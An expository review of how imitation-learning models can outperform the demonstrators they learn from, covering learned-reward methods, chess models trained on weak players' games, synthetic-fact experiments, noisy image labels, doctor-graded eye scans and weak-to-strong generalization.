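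Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, assume that the learner also knows which features of behaviour are desirable. In their model, the reward is a weighted sum of measurable features, such as a car's speed and how well it avoids collisions, and the learner doesn't know the weights. An earlier algorithm by Abbeel and Ng matched the teacher's total on every feature, so the learner earned about as much reward as the teacher whatever the weights were. This meant that a learner with a bad teacher was almost as bad as the teacher.

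Syed and Schapire assume in addition that no weight is negative, so that more of any feature is never worse. They treat learning as a game in which an opponent chooses the weights that make the apprentice look worst beside its teacher. The apprentice picks the strategy with the largest guaranteed lead:

v* = max over strategies of [min over weights of (apprentice's reward − teacher's reward)].

This value is never negative, because the apprentice can always copy the teacher. It is positive when some strategy beats the teacher on every feature.

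They tested the method in a simulated car on a three-lane road. One teacher drove fast and had 1.1 collisions per second, while its apprentice drove just as fast and had 0.5. Another teacher drove slowly, tried to hit other cars and often left the road. Its apprentice drove at medium speed, hit nothing and stayed on the road. An apprentice with no teacher matched this second apprentice on all three measures, so the improvement over the second teacher came entirely from the list of good features.

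Syed and Schapire advise designers who are unsure whether a feature is good or bad to include both the feature and its negative. Every gain on one is then a loss on the other. If they do this for every feature, v* becomes zero and the apprentice only mimics its teacher again.

### Learning from a ranking

Sometimes people can't list the good features but can say which of two attempts went better. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, use such rankings in a method called T-REX. A neural network gives each moment of a demonstration a score, and R_i is the sum of the scores in demonstration i. Training adjusts the network so that

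e^(R_j) / (e^(R_i) + e^(R_j))

is close to 1 whenever j ranks above i. A second program then practises the task by reinforcement learning, with the network's scores as its reward.

Any behaviour is optimal if the reward is always zero, so the demonstrations need a ranking to rule that reward out. A reward of zero would score every attempt the same, which contradicts the ranking. To fit the ranking, the network has to find features that become more common as play improves. If those features still matter beyond the level of the best demonstration, the program can use them to outperform it.

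Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari video games, using twelve demonstrations per game from partly trained programs. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games and more than doubled its score in four. In Breakout, it scored 221, compared with 32 for the best demonstration. These figures come from the best of three training runs per game, so they somewhat overstate the method's typical performance. With recordings of human novices, T-REX beat the best human attempt in three of five games.

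The failures came from learned rewards that stopped tracking the real score. In Hero, T-REX scored zero, while the best demonstration scored 13,235. In Pong, its learned reward favored long games without a clear winner. In Q*bert, the learned reward predicted real scores poorly, but T-REX still scored about forty times as much as the best demonstration by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that appeared in none of the demonstrations.

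The rankings don't have to be perfect. In a simulated running task, T-REX worked even when about 15 per cent of the pairs were in the wrong order. Paid online workers who ranked the Atari recordings put 63 to 88 per cent of the pairs in the right order, depending on the game. With their rankings, T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of eight games.

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduces a follow-up method, D-REX, which ranks attempts without needing a person to judge them. It first trains a clone of the demonstrator, then makes the clone choose random actions some fraction of the time and ranks attempts with fewer random actions higher. The method assumes that the demonstrator plays better than chance and that more randomness makes play worse. D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks,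 again counting the best of three runs. The exception was Pong, where the best demonstration scored 14 and D-REX scored −9.5.

The same paper gives a sufficient condition for beating the demonstrator's average. Let ε be the largest error in the learned reward at any moment, and let γ, a number slightly below 1, be the factor by which each later moment counts for less. The method is certain to succeed if

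(best possible reward − demonstrator's reward) > e + 2ε / (1 − γ),

where e measures how far the learned strategy departs from the best one in the features it collects. With γ at 0.99, an error of only 0.01 per moment adds up to 2. If the reward per moment is at most 1, the total can't exceed 100, so the guarantee never covers a demonstrator who is within 2 points of the best possible total. The better the demonstrator, the more accurate the learned reward has to be.

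T-REX and D-REX both end with reinforcement learning, so both need an environment in which to train a policy. They are imitation methods only in that they infer the goal from demonstrations.

### Asking for a high score

A simpler way to use information about quality is to write the final score at the top of each record. The model learns to predict the next action from the situation and the score, and users then ask it for a high score. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, show what this does with unlimited data. In situation s, the model chooses action a with the probability

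(how often demonstrators chose a in s) × (how often a led to the requested score) / (how often anything did).

The model therefore still imitates, but it gives more weight to choices that came before the requested score.

This works well when the same actions always have the same results and the requested score occurs in the data. It can fail when results depend on luck. Suppose a safe move always scores 0.9 points, while a gamble scores 1 point 10 per cent of the time and otherwise nothing. Only gamblers score 1, so a model asked for 1 always gambles and averages 0.1. Asking for 0.9 would solve the problem in this case.

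In another of their examples, no request makes the model always choose the best move. A strong move wins 90 per cent of the time, but demonstrators choose it only 10 per cent of the time and otherwise choose a weak move that wins 10 per cent of the time. Each move accounts for half of the demonstrators' wins, so a model asked to win chooses each half the time. It wins 50 per cent of its games, compared with 18 per cent for the demonstrators and 90 per cent for a player who always chose the strong move.

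High scores may also be too rare to learn from. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a task that involves no luck, yet the model needs about 10^(H/2) recorded attempts to learn it, where H is the number of steps. A task with twenty steps would require about ten billion attempts.

Asking a model for a higher score than anyone in its training data achieved is even riskier. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that results follow the requested score up to about the best score in the data, then drop steeply when the request goes higher.

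A label can also describe the player instead of the attempt. Suppose each chess record starts with the player's rating, which estimates strength from past results. A model asked for moves by a player rated 1500 then imitates the mixture of players with that rating. At temperature 1, the proof about averages applies within that group. If nobody in the data has the requested rating, there are no records to support the request.

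### Joining the good parts

Some records include the reward for each step as well as the total, so a program can join the good parts of different attempts. Suppose one walker reaches a village in an hour and takes three more to get to the coast. Another takes three hours to reach the village, then one to reach the coast by a better path. Both walks take four hours, but joining the faster part of each gives a two-hour walk. Asking a model for a two-hour walk doesn't help, because no record shows one.

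Offline reinforcement learning finds the two-hour route by working backwards. It calculates the best route onward from the village, then the best route to the village, and joins the two. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that a model asked for a high score can't, in general, join routes this way, even with unlimited data.

Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, put numbers on the difference. Their bounds on the reward lost, compared with the best possible strategy, are roughly

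cloning: (C − 1)H/2 + SH/N

offline reinforcement learning: √(CSH/N) + CSH/N.

N is the number of recorded steps, H measures the length of the task and S is the number of possible situations. C measures how badly the data cover the best strategy, and equals 1 when that strategy produced the data. More data shrinks the second bound towards zero but leaves (C − 1)H/2 in the first. The clone in this analysis takes actions in the same proportions as the recorded data, mistakes included, as sampling at temperature 1 does. The comparison therefore doesn't cover greedy imitators.

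The bound for offline reinforcement learning is useful only if C is finite, which requires every action of the best strategy to occur somewhere in the data. The program can join recorded steps in a new order, but the bound does not cover steps that nobody took. Kumar and colleagues prove that when the data come from a perfect demonstrator, no method can improve on cloning in the worst case by more than slowly growing factors.

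### Recent work on imperfect demonstrators

Often the only extra information about the actions is who took them. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) treat each demonstrator as a blend of one good and one bad strategy, in unknown proportions. They train a classifier to guess which demonstrator produced each action. Suppose it attributes some actions mainly to Hal and others mainly to Ivy. If Hal and Ivy differ in skill, one set of actions is better, but an expert has to check a handful of them to determine which. The method then uses its estimates as a reward while a program practises.

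In simulated robot tasks with six demonstrators, whose share of good actions ranged from 10 to 90 per cent, the method earned at least twice as much as plain cloning in every task. It roughly matched a program that learned from the good actions alone. It was less successful when all six demonstrators had similar skill, with between 5 and 15 per cent good actions. Before practice, only 43 to 79 per cent of the actions it marked as good were good, though practice raised this to at least 88 per cent. Similar skill is the most favourable case for a vote, but it removes the signal this method relies on. The good actions came from a fully trained program, so the method mostly had to find expertise that was already in the data.

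Song, Mittal and Jain (2026), in *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate*, studied tasks in which people operating a robot by remote control succeeded in at most one attempt out of ten: carrying a plate of loose tomatoes, standing a marker upright and pouring wine. The causes of failure were clear, such as the plate tilting too far. An AI coding agent used these failures to write rules that corrected the operators' commands as they worked, and revised the rules after each round of attempts. The success rate rose to between 70 and 90 per cent.

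Robots trained on the resulting recordings, including the failed attempts, succeeded 70 per cent of the time with the tomatoes and 60 per cent with the marker and the wine. They did far better than the operators could unaided, but no better in any task than the operators did with the rules in place. The robots also relied on the rules. When Song and colleagues switched the rules off, the same robots succeeded 40 per cent of the time with the marker and the wine, and never with the tomatoes.

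## Chess models trained on weak players

The proofs about averaging do not establish whether a greedy imitator keeps its advantage through a whole game, in positions its demonstrators rarely reached. Zhang and colleagues tested this with ChessFormers, the chess models they trained on weak players' games.

Chess suits the question because ratings put people and programs on one scale. The gap between two ratings predicts how a match will go. Under the Elo formula, a player who is ahead by d points should average

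1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, with a draw counting as half a point. A lead of 100 points predicts a score of 64 per cent, and a lead of 500 points predicts 95 per cent. The free chess site Lichess uses a related system called Glicko-2, which also tracks how uncertain each rating is. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, put the average Lichess rating at 1525, with 5 per cent of people below 1000 and 10 per cent above 2000.

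### The ChessFormer experiment

Zhang and colleagues started from about a billion games that people played on Lichess between January and October 2023. They trained each model only on games between players rated below a cutoff of 1000, 1300 or 1500, and named the model after its cutoff. Each model has 50 million parameters and is a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. Training took 100,000 steps of about 125,000 characters each.

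The model learned to predict chess games one character at a time from text such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6". It was given neither the rules nor an image of the board, so to play a legal move, it had to infer where every piece stood from the earlier moves. The text left out the players' ratings and gave the result only at the end of the game, so the model couldn't use the result to favor the winner's moves.

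To rate the models, Zhang and colleagues had them play Stockfish, a chess engine with adjustable levels. They first estimated Lichess ratings for three of its levels from several hundred games against Maia bots, which are older imitation models with Lichess accounts. Levels 1, 3 and 5 had ratings of 1552, 1842 and 2142. Each ChessFormer then played 100 games against each of these three levels, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

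At a temperature of 0.001, which is practically greedy sampling, ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, though Zhang and colleagues put ChessFormer 1000 nearer 1450 elsewhere in the paper. Even 1450 is 450 points above the model's cutoff, enough to predict a score of 93 per cent against the highest-rated players it learned from. Across temperatures from 0.001 to 1.5, the two models beat their cutoffs only at low temperatures, as the proofs predict. ChessFormer 1500 did not beat its cutoff at any temperature, and Zhang and colleagues describe its rating as similar to that of the players in its data.

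### A few positions account for most of the gain

Lowering the temperature could improve almost every move slightly or a few moves a great deal. To find out which, Zhang and colleagues took 100 games that ChessFormer 1000 had played against Stockfish level 1 at a temperature of 0.001. For each of its moves, about 38 per game, they drew 100 alternative moves from the same model at temperature 1. Stockfish then estimated the chance of winning after every move. They define the "favor" of a low temperature in a given position as

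(expected chance of winning at the low temperature) − (expected chance of winning at temperature 1).

Both terms refer to the same position, so the difference between them reflects only the choice of a single move. Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison at a temperature of 0.75.

| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Average favor | Plays Stockfish's top move | Plays one of its top three | Plays one of its top five |
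|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8% | 0 | 22.6% | 44.0% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 0.99 points | 25.1% | 47.8% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 39.95% | 2.15 points | 29.6% | 54.3% | 66.9% |

In many positions the temperature made little difference, but in some it raised the chance of winning by more than 5 percentage points. One would expect this if weak players mostly choose acceptable moves and occasionally blunder at a critical moment, each in their own way.

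In one of the paper's examples, White has pinned a black rook against the black queen, and Black loses heavily unless the rook moves to e4. As the temperature falls, the model's choices converge on that move. In another example, Black's queen can capture a bishop or a rook, but White would then take the queen. At a low temperature, the model captures a pawn with check instead.

An average gain of 2.15 points can add up because the model has about 38 chances per game to benefit from it. Even at the lowest temperature, the model plays Stockfish's top choice less than a third of the time, so its extra strength seems to come more from avoiding bad moves than from finding the best ones.

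This analysis uses the model at temperature 1 as its baseline, though, not the people it learned from. An imperfect copy of those people will give some probability to moves that no player would make, and a low temperature removes those moves too. Some of the 2.15 points may therefore come from correcting the model's own errors rather than averaging out human ones.

### Why ChessFormer 1500 did not improve

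Zhang and colleagues suspect that the players in the model's training data made too few scattered mistakes. They suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who also makes random errors, so a vote that removes those errors leaves play at the 1500 level. They suggest that players rated 1500 don't resemble noisy players rated 2000 in the same way.

To test the idea, they measured how much players disagree about what to do in the same position. If a share p of players chooses each move, the normalized entropy is

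−(sum of p · log₂ p over all moves) / log₂(number of legal moves).

It equals 0 when everybody plays the same move and 1 when every legal move is equally popular. If there are 32 legal moves and players split evenly between two of them, it is 0.2.

They sampled a million games from each dataset and averaged the entropy over positions with more than 100 recorded moves, roughly 2,700 to 3,200 positions per dataset. The average was highest for players rated below 1000, lower for those below 1300 and lowest for those below 1500, as their explanation predicts.

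The explanation is still a hypothesis, partly because Zhang and colleagues could measure disagreement only in the opening, the start of the middlegame and some endgames. They couldn't measure it elsewhere because most positions after about move 16 occur only once in the data. Players memorize many openings, and stronger players may agree more there because they have learned the same sequences. Such agreement would be weak evidence of how scattered their blunders are later in the game.

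Entropy also doesn't measure whether the most popular move is good, and greedy sampling helps only if it is. With only three datasets, it's hard to separate the effect of disagreement from everything else that changes as players improve. Zhang and colleagues varied disagreement directly only in an artificial classification task. A direct test in chess would compare groups of players with the same rating who differ in how varied their moves are.

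A competing explanation is that a network of this size, playing without seeing the board, can't get much past a rating of 1500 whatever games it learns from. That would also explain why models with rating cutoffs 500 points apart all reached similar ratings.

Later work counts against it. In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) matched a larger chess model against ChessFormer 1500 and Chess-GPT for 200 games each. Chess-GPT is an imitation model of the same size as ChessFormer. ChessFormer 1500 lost by 363 Elo points and Chess-GPT by 166, so Chess-GPT appears to be about 200 points stronger. Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) report in *Mixture of Masters* that Chess-GPT's training games had no rating limit.

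Frisoni and colleagues built models that imitate individual grandmasters, starting from each of the three ChessFormers and from Chess-GPT. The models built on the ChessFormers got only slightly better as the cutoff rose, while those built on Chess-GPT were much stronger. A network of 50 million parameters can evidently play better if it learns from a wider range of players. This suggests that the data caused ChessFormer 1500's result, but it doesn't establish that the data's diversity is what matters.

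### The Maia committee

The idea for the ChessFormer study came from Maia, a family of chess bots. Zhang and colleagues had noticed that a version trained on games by players rated between 1100 and 1200 consistently played at about 1500.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg built Maia to predict human moves rather than to play as well as possible. They trained nine networks, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100–1199 to 1900–1999. Each was trained on 12 million Lichess games in which both players came from its band. Maia takes the board and the last six moves by each side as input, and it outputs the move with the highest predicted probability, without looking ahead. The best version matched 53 per cent of the moves people made.

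Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues announced the Maia bots to Lichess users in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, and said that each bot plays above the rating band of the players it learned from. They compared a game against Maia 1100 to "playing a committee of 1100-rated players", whose individual mistakes tend to average out.

Three of the bots have played on Lichess for years, so their ratings can be used to test this claim. Lichess gives each account a separate rating for each speed of play. The table lists ratings from several dates and shows a range where they differ.

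| Bot | Training band | Blitz | Rapid | Classical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 1100–1199 | 1432–1458 | 1502–1530 | 1576–1582 |
| Maia 1500 | 1500–1599 | 1498 | 1662–1694 | 1637 |
| Maia 1900 | 1900–1999 | 1644–1686 | no figure | 1728 |

The advantage shrinks as the training band rises, and then reverses. In blitz, where games last a few minutes, both of Maia 1100's Lichess ratings are at least 233 points above the top of its band. Maia 1500's rating is just below the bottom of its band, and both of Maia 1900's are at least 214 points below the bottom of its band. Moving the training band up by 800 points raised the bot's blitz rating by only about 200 to 250.

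The slower games show the same trend, although Maia 1500 does better in them. Its rapid rating was 1662 on one Lichess page and 1694 on a later one, which are 63 and 95 points above the top of its band. Maia 1900's classical rating comes from a player's blog on Lichess and is the least reliable number in the table, but it is 172 points below the bottom of the bot's band.

The ratings drift over time, but not enough to change this pattern. Between earlier and later Lichess pages, Maia 1100's rapid rating fell from 1530 to 1502, and Maia 1900's blitz rating rose from 1644 to 1686. The claim that every Maia plays above its band may have been true at launch, but it doesn't hold for Maia 1900 in these figures.

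A lack of diversity can't fully explain why Maia 1900 plays worse than the players it was trained on. If players rated in the 1900s made no scattered mistakes, voting would bring no benefit, but a faithful copy should still play about as well as they do. Stronger players probably calculate further ahead, which Maia cannot do, and Badanin notes that chess networks without search still make tactical errors that an engine would avoid. Regular opponents may also learn a bot's habits and exploit them. Being unable to calculate ahead could have held ChessFormer 1500 back too, by cancelling whatever it gained from averaging.

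Maia's developers also argue on their University of Toronto project page that weak players are not simply strong players who make random errors. Random blunders would be unpredictable, but Maia predicts the exact move more than a quarter of the time even when a player makes a terrible mistake. Maia 1100 predicts the moves of players rated 1100 better than those of players rated 1900. The developers conclude that an "1100-rated style" exists.

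Comparing different versions of Maia also suggests that weaker players share some mistakes. Random errors don't change which move is the most common, so if players rated 1100 differed from players rated 1900 only by making more random errors, Maia 1100 and Maia 1900 would nearly always choose the same move. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that they chose the same move in only 65 per cent of positions. Some of the differences will be between equally good moves, and others will come from imperfect training, but some are shared mistakes. Anderson and colleagues show a position with a tempting but wrong pawn move, b6, which the Maia models predict people will play until they reach a rating of about 1500. A vote among players rated 1100 would choose that move too, so greedy sampling can't remove the mistake.

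### Lower temperatures help without a human crowd

Chess networks that never learned from human games also play much better at low temperatures. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski studied one such network in 2026. It uses the *Chessformer* (2026) architecture, as does the newest version of Maia. Despite the similar name, this architecture is unrelated to the ChessFormers of Zhang and colleagues.

*Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) starts with a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project. The network had learned to copy how often a search program examined each possible move while playing against itself. Miłosz and colleagues trained several versions of it further by self-play, using the game's result (win, draw or loss) as the reward. They then held a tournament among ten combinations of network and sampling method, each of which drew its moves at random according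 to the network's probabilities.

The ratings spanned about 670 Elo points, but only about 30 in a comparable tournament where the versions always played their most likely move. Miłosz and colleagues conclude that when a network's moves are sampled, its strength mostly reflects how concentrated its probabilities are, because a network with spread-out probabilities wastes turns on unlikely moves.

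Entrants with more concentrated probabilities tended to finish higher, but the pattern is only rough. The four with the most concentrated probabilities all finished more than 600 points above the original network sampled at temperature 1. The order is less regular among the other entrants, and one with widely spread probabilities finished 224 points ahead of another whose probabilities were far more concentrated.

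In the cleanest comparison, which involves only the original network, Miłosz and colleagues lowered the sampling temperature towards zero as the outcome of the game became clearer. The network's rating rose by 361 points without further training. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports a larger difference for another Leela network, which was rated 2268 when it always played its most likely move and 1367 when it sampled at temperature 1.

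Neither network was trained on a crowd of people whose moves it could average. Each gained from a lower temperature because sampling at temperature 1 sometimes makes a network play lower-probability moves. A large gain from lowering the temperature is therefore not evidence that a model plays better than the players it learned from. The network in *Beyond Search-Imitation* learned from a search program that plays better than it does, so the extra 361 points only bring it closer to that program's level. For ChessFormer, the evidence has to come from comparing the model's rating with the cutoff on its training data, so the accuracy of those ratings matters.

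### How far to trust the ratings

Each ChessFormer played 300 games, but most of the information about its strength comes from the 100 games against Stockfish level 1. A player rated 1450 should score about 36 per cent against level 1, but only about 10 per cent against level 3 and 2 per cent against level 5. Badanin puts the uncertainty from 100 games at about 70 points either way, and the ratings of the Stockfish levels have margins of error of 45 to 59 points. These errors are far too small to explain ChessFormer 1000's lead of at least 450 points, and probably too small to explain ChessFormer 1300's lead of about 200. But they could easily hide a modest gain or loss for ChessFormer 1500.

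Illegal moves may have affected that result too. Lichess prevents people from making illegal moves, but a ChessFormer loses the game after five failed attempts. At a temperature of 0.001 the model will almost certainly choose the same move all five times, so retries rarely help, whereas at temperature 1 a retry can produce a different, legal move. The rule therefore favours high temperatures and can't explain why low ones did better.

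Penalizing illegal moves probably makes the low-temperature ratings too low. Frisoni and colleagues used a stricter rule, under which one illegal move lost the game, and their models completed only about 78 to 87 per cent of games without one. When they allowed only legal moves, the average score of their five best models against Stockfish's lowest level rose from 64 to 77 per cent, a gain of about 110 rating points. If ChessFormer 1500 made illegal moves as often as those models, allowing only legal moves would have lifted its rating above its cutoff.

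The calibration adds a different kind of uncertainty, because no person played against a ChessFormer. The Maia bots got their ratings from games against people, Stockfish got its ratings from games against the bots, and the ChessFormers got theirs from games against Stockfish. Strength against one type of opponent doesn't always carry over to another. Miłosz and colleagues mention a much stronger chess network that was rated 2895 against people on Lichess but 2299 in a tournament of engines. Weakened versions of Stockfish also make different mistakes from people, because they add random amounts to their evaluations of moves. Frisoni and colleagues warn against comparing ratings across such set-ups.

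Maia 1100 plays people directly, and its blitz and rapid ratings of about 1430 to 1530 provide some reassurance here. They are close to the ratings of ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300, whose cutoffs are below and above Maia 1100's training band.

The cutoffs apply to players' ratings, which can understate the skill of someone who is improving quickly or sometimes loses on purpose. A few of the many players rated below 1000 may really play at 1400 or better. The experiment shows that ChessFormer 1000 plays far above the highest rating in its data. This is slightly weaker than showing that it plays better than every player in the data.

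Time pressure is harder to rule out as an explanation. People on Lichess play against a clock, and their ratings reflect rushed blunders and games lost on time. Badanin found that 24.5 per cent of blitz games end because a player runs out of time. Fatigue and a low clock don't affect a model's play, so it might earn a higher rating than the players it was trained on even if its moves were no better than the ones they make when they have time to think.

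Other researchers filter out rushed moves. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg left out the fastest games and any moves made by players with less than 30 seconds left. The test data for the newest Maia in *Chessformer* stop when either player first drops below 30 seconds, because later moves are noisier. Zhang and colleagues describe no such filter, so some of the mistakes their models averaged out were probably due to haste. Removing those mistakes still counts as transcendence, but it is less impressive than correcting errors of judgement.

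If time pressure explained most of the advantage, the advantage should be greatest in fast games, but Maia 1100's lead over its band is larger in rapid and classical games than in blitz. However, its bullet rating of 1520, from games of a minute or two per player, is higher than its blitz rating. Each speed has its own pool of players, so these comparisons are rough. A better test would be to use Stockfish to compare the model's moves with those of weak players in positions where the players had plenty of time left.

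## Experiments with invented facts, noisy labels and weak teachers

Chess ratings leave some doubt about how good the demonstrators were. Abreu and colleagues avoided this problem by making up the facts that their demonstrators wrote about. The researchers therefore knew every right answer and could choose how much each demonstrator knew and where it made mistakes.

### Demonstrators in an invented world

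The experiment's database keeps the structure of one drawn from Wikidata, a public collection of facts, but a language model replaced the names with fictional ones. It contains about 25,000 people, places and things, linked by 54,500 facts of 39 types. One invented fact, which no model could have read before, is that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss.

Each simulated demonstrator gets its own copy of the facts, with errors. To make a false fact, the program swaps one of the two names for another of the same type, so a wrong place of death is still a place. To write a paragraph, the demonstrator picks a name at random and states its facts about that name in plain sentences. The researchers used millions of these paragraphs to fine-tune, or further train, GPT-2, a small language model from 2019 that had already learned from other text. They then tested the model by having it complete sentences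 that were missing the final name.

In the denoising experiment, all demonstrators knew about the same share of the facts and wrote about everything equally often. With 100 demonstrators who each knew about 20 per cent of the facts, the model got more than 80 per cent right under greedy sampling. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to the demonstrators' level, as the proofs about averaging predict. A hidden expert can't explain the gain, because the facts each demonstrator knew were chosen at random. With 54,500 facts, the shares would vary so little that the best of the 100 demonstrators would know only about 20.4 per cent.

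The number of demonstrators matters because each one repeats the same false beliefs about Glimmerhold every time. A model trained on a single demonstrator therefore sees no other answers to average with the false ones. But two demonstrators seldom hold the same false belief. If they never did, the correct answer would be the most common one for every fact that at least two of them knew. That would be 62 per cent of the facts with ten demonstrators and practically all of them with a hundred. The trained models did less well than this, presumably because some false answers coincided and the models learned imperfectly.

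In the selection experiment, the demonstrators were specialists who knew only 1 or 10 per cent of the facts overall. The researchers sorted the facts into 5,000 clusters of closely connected ones and gave each demonstrator an accuracy s for each cluster. When a fact came up, the demonstrator wrote it down with probability

αs + (1 − α).

Demonstrators never write about clusters they know nothing about when α = 1, but at α = 0.8 they write down a fifth of the facts in those clusters and get all of them wrong. If a demonstrator knows a tenth of the clusters perfectly and nothing about the rest, and all clusters are the same size, 36 per cent of its sentences are true at α = 0.8, compared with 100 per cent at α = 1.

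The model's accuracy rose with α, consistent with the theorem about selection. With enough demonstrators it came close to 100 per cent, even when each demonstrator knew only 1 per cent of the facts. The researchers tried only values of α from 0.8 to 1, so the experiment does not cover people who write mostly about what they don't know. The false facts seem to come from the same kind of random swap as before, so voting could have removed many of them. Some of the gain may therefore be due to denoising rather than selection, which Abreu and colleagues present as a remedy for misconceptions that non-specialists share.

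### Questions that no demonstrator could answer

In the generalization experiment, each demonstrator knew one cluster of facts and made no mistakes about it. The questions took two steps, such as which award the screenwriter of a certain film received. The training data contained the single facts and up to 80,000 two-step examples in which both facts came from the same cluster. The test questions joined facts from two different clusters. Because this task was harder, the experiment used a larger model, Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters.

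With all 80,000 examples, the model answered 34 per cent of the test questions correctly. Always naming the most common answer of the right type would score 20 per cent, so the model gained 14 points by combining facts. It recalled the single facts almost perfectly, so its errors came from failing to combine them.

This fits the argument about simple rules only loosely, because accuracy climbed steadily as the researchers added examples. Under that argument, it should have jumped once the examples outnumbered the single facts by some margin.

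Rewording the single-fact paragraphs in several styles raised accuracy to 37 per cent, while rewording the two-step examples made no difference. Accuracy exceeded 60 per cent when the model wrote out its reasoning, naming the screenwriter before the award.

Once the name is written out, the task is selection again, because some demonstrator knows the answer to each step. The 60 per cent figure is therefore evidence of selection done twice, and the 34 and 37 per cent figures measure generalization better.

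### Image labels that are mostly wrong

Image classifiers allow a harsher test of denoising, because researchers can deliberately corrupt correct labels. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained networks on a fixed set of correct labels and many more labels drawn uniformly at random, then tested them on clean data.

| Pictures | Random labels added per correct label | Training labels that are right | Accuracy of the best network |
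|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (10 classes) | 100 | 10.9% | 91% |
| Small photographs (10 classes) | 10 | 18.2% | 85% |
| Large photographs (1,000 classes) | 5 | 16.8% | 70%, counting any of its top five guesses |

Random guessing would label 10 per cent of the digits correctly. The labels in the first row are barely more accurate than that, yet the network trained on them was right 91 per cent of the time.

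Training adjusts a network after each small batch of examples. Rolnick and colleagues suggest that the adjustments from random labels point in different directions and roughly cancel, while those from correct labels add up. Consistent with this, larger batches made the networks more robust. Noisier labels require more data, however. To reach 90 per cent accuracy on the digits, the network needed 2,000 correct labels when each came with ten random ones, and 10,000 when each came with fifty.

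They also made some wrong labels more common than others, with 20 noisy labels for each correct one. Accuracy hardly changed until the most common wrong label was nearly as common as the right one. The plurality rule therefore holds up well for real networks with limited data. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves the matching result for evenly spread errors and unlimited data. Under those conditions, certain networks reach the best possible accuracy if the share of wrong labels is below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes. In the table's first row, 89.1 per cent of the labels are wrong, just below the 90 per cent limit for ten classes.

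In that experiment, the same digit could appear many times with different labels, although a check with fresh pictures gave nearly identical results. In *Who Said What*, Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) gave each digit a single fixed label. Their network misclassified 1.01 per cent of test digits when trained on correct labels, 2.29 per cent when half the labels were wrong, and 8.23 per cent when 80 per cent were wrong. Since each picture had only one label, the network must have combined information from similar pictures, as a chess model has to do with positions that occur only once.

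Guan and colleagues also worked out what a bad label is worth. A correct label for one of ten equally common digits carries ln 10, or 2.3, units of information. A label that is right 20 per cent of the time, with its errors spread evenly over the other nine digits, carries

ln 10 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.8 ln(0.8/9) ≈ 0.044.

By this measure, 60,000 such labels are worth about 1,150 correct ones. In practice, about 1,000 correct labels gave similar results.

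### Eye scans graded by doctors

Guan and colleagues mainly wanted to learn from real disagreements. Diabetes can damage the retina, and doctors grade the damage from photographs on a five-point scale. Two doctors grading the same photograph agreed only 55.4 per cent of the time. A doctor who graded the same photograph again later gave the same grade 70.7 per cent of the time.

The training set had 126,522 scans, each graded by at least one of 54 ophthalmologists or final-year trainees. For the 3,547 test scans, three retina specialists discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus. A network trained on the doctors' average opinion of each scan differed from that consensus on 23.83 per cent of test scans.

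The researchers then gave the network a separate output for each of the 30 busiest doctors, and one more for all the others combined. The network learned to predict each doctor's grades, and averaging these predictions cut the error to 21.86 per cent. Giving some doctors more weight than others cut it to 20.58 per cent. The network learned these weights from the doctors' grades alone. Letting the weights vary from scan to scan brought no further gain, so the study found no sign that a doctor's reliability depended on the scan.

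None of this shows that the network beat its doctors, because the paper doesn't give any doctor's accuracy on the test scans. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) does compare doctors with a different network, trained on more than 1.6 million images. The comparison uses weighted kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance that penalizes large misses more than small ones and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. The network scored 0.84 against a consensus of retina specialists, while three ophthalmologists scored between 0.80 and 0.84 and their majority verdict scored 0.87.

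The network matched the best of the three ophthalmologists but did worse than their majority vote. The researchers had also tuned its settings on 3,737 images with consensus grades, which is help that a pure imitator lacks. The result fell far short of the digit experiment's, partly because the doctors were already good and partly because many of their mistakes were caused by something in the image. Krause and colleagues examined the disagreements between the ophthalmologists' majority and the consensus, and found that 36 per cent came from missed microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in blood vessels, and 20 per cent from artefacts. Dust on a camera lens, for example, can look like disease to several doctors at once.

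### Strong students and weak teachers

An imitator can also start out with far more general knowledge than its demonstrator. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They fine-tuned a small model, the teacher, on correct answers to a task. The teacher then labelled new examples, and a much larger pretrained model, the student, learned from those labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels and treated its accuracy as a ceiling. Their measure of success is

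gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

If the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time, the student is right 70 per cent of the time and the ceiling is 80 per cent, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling.

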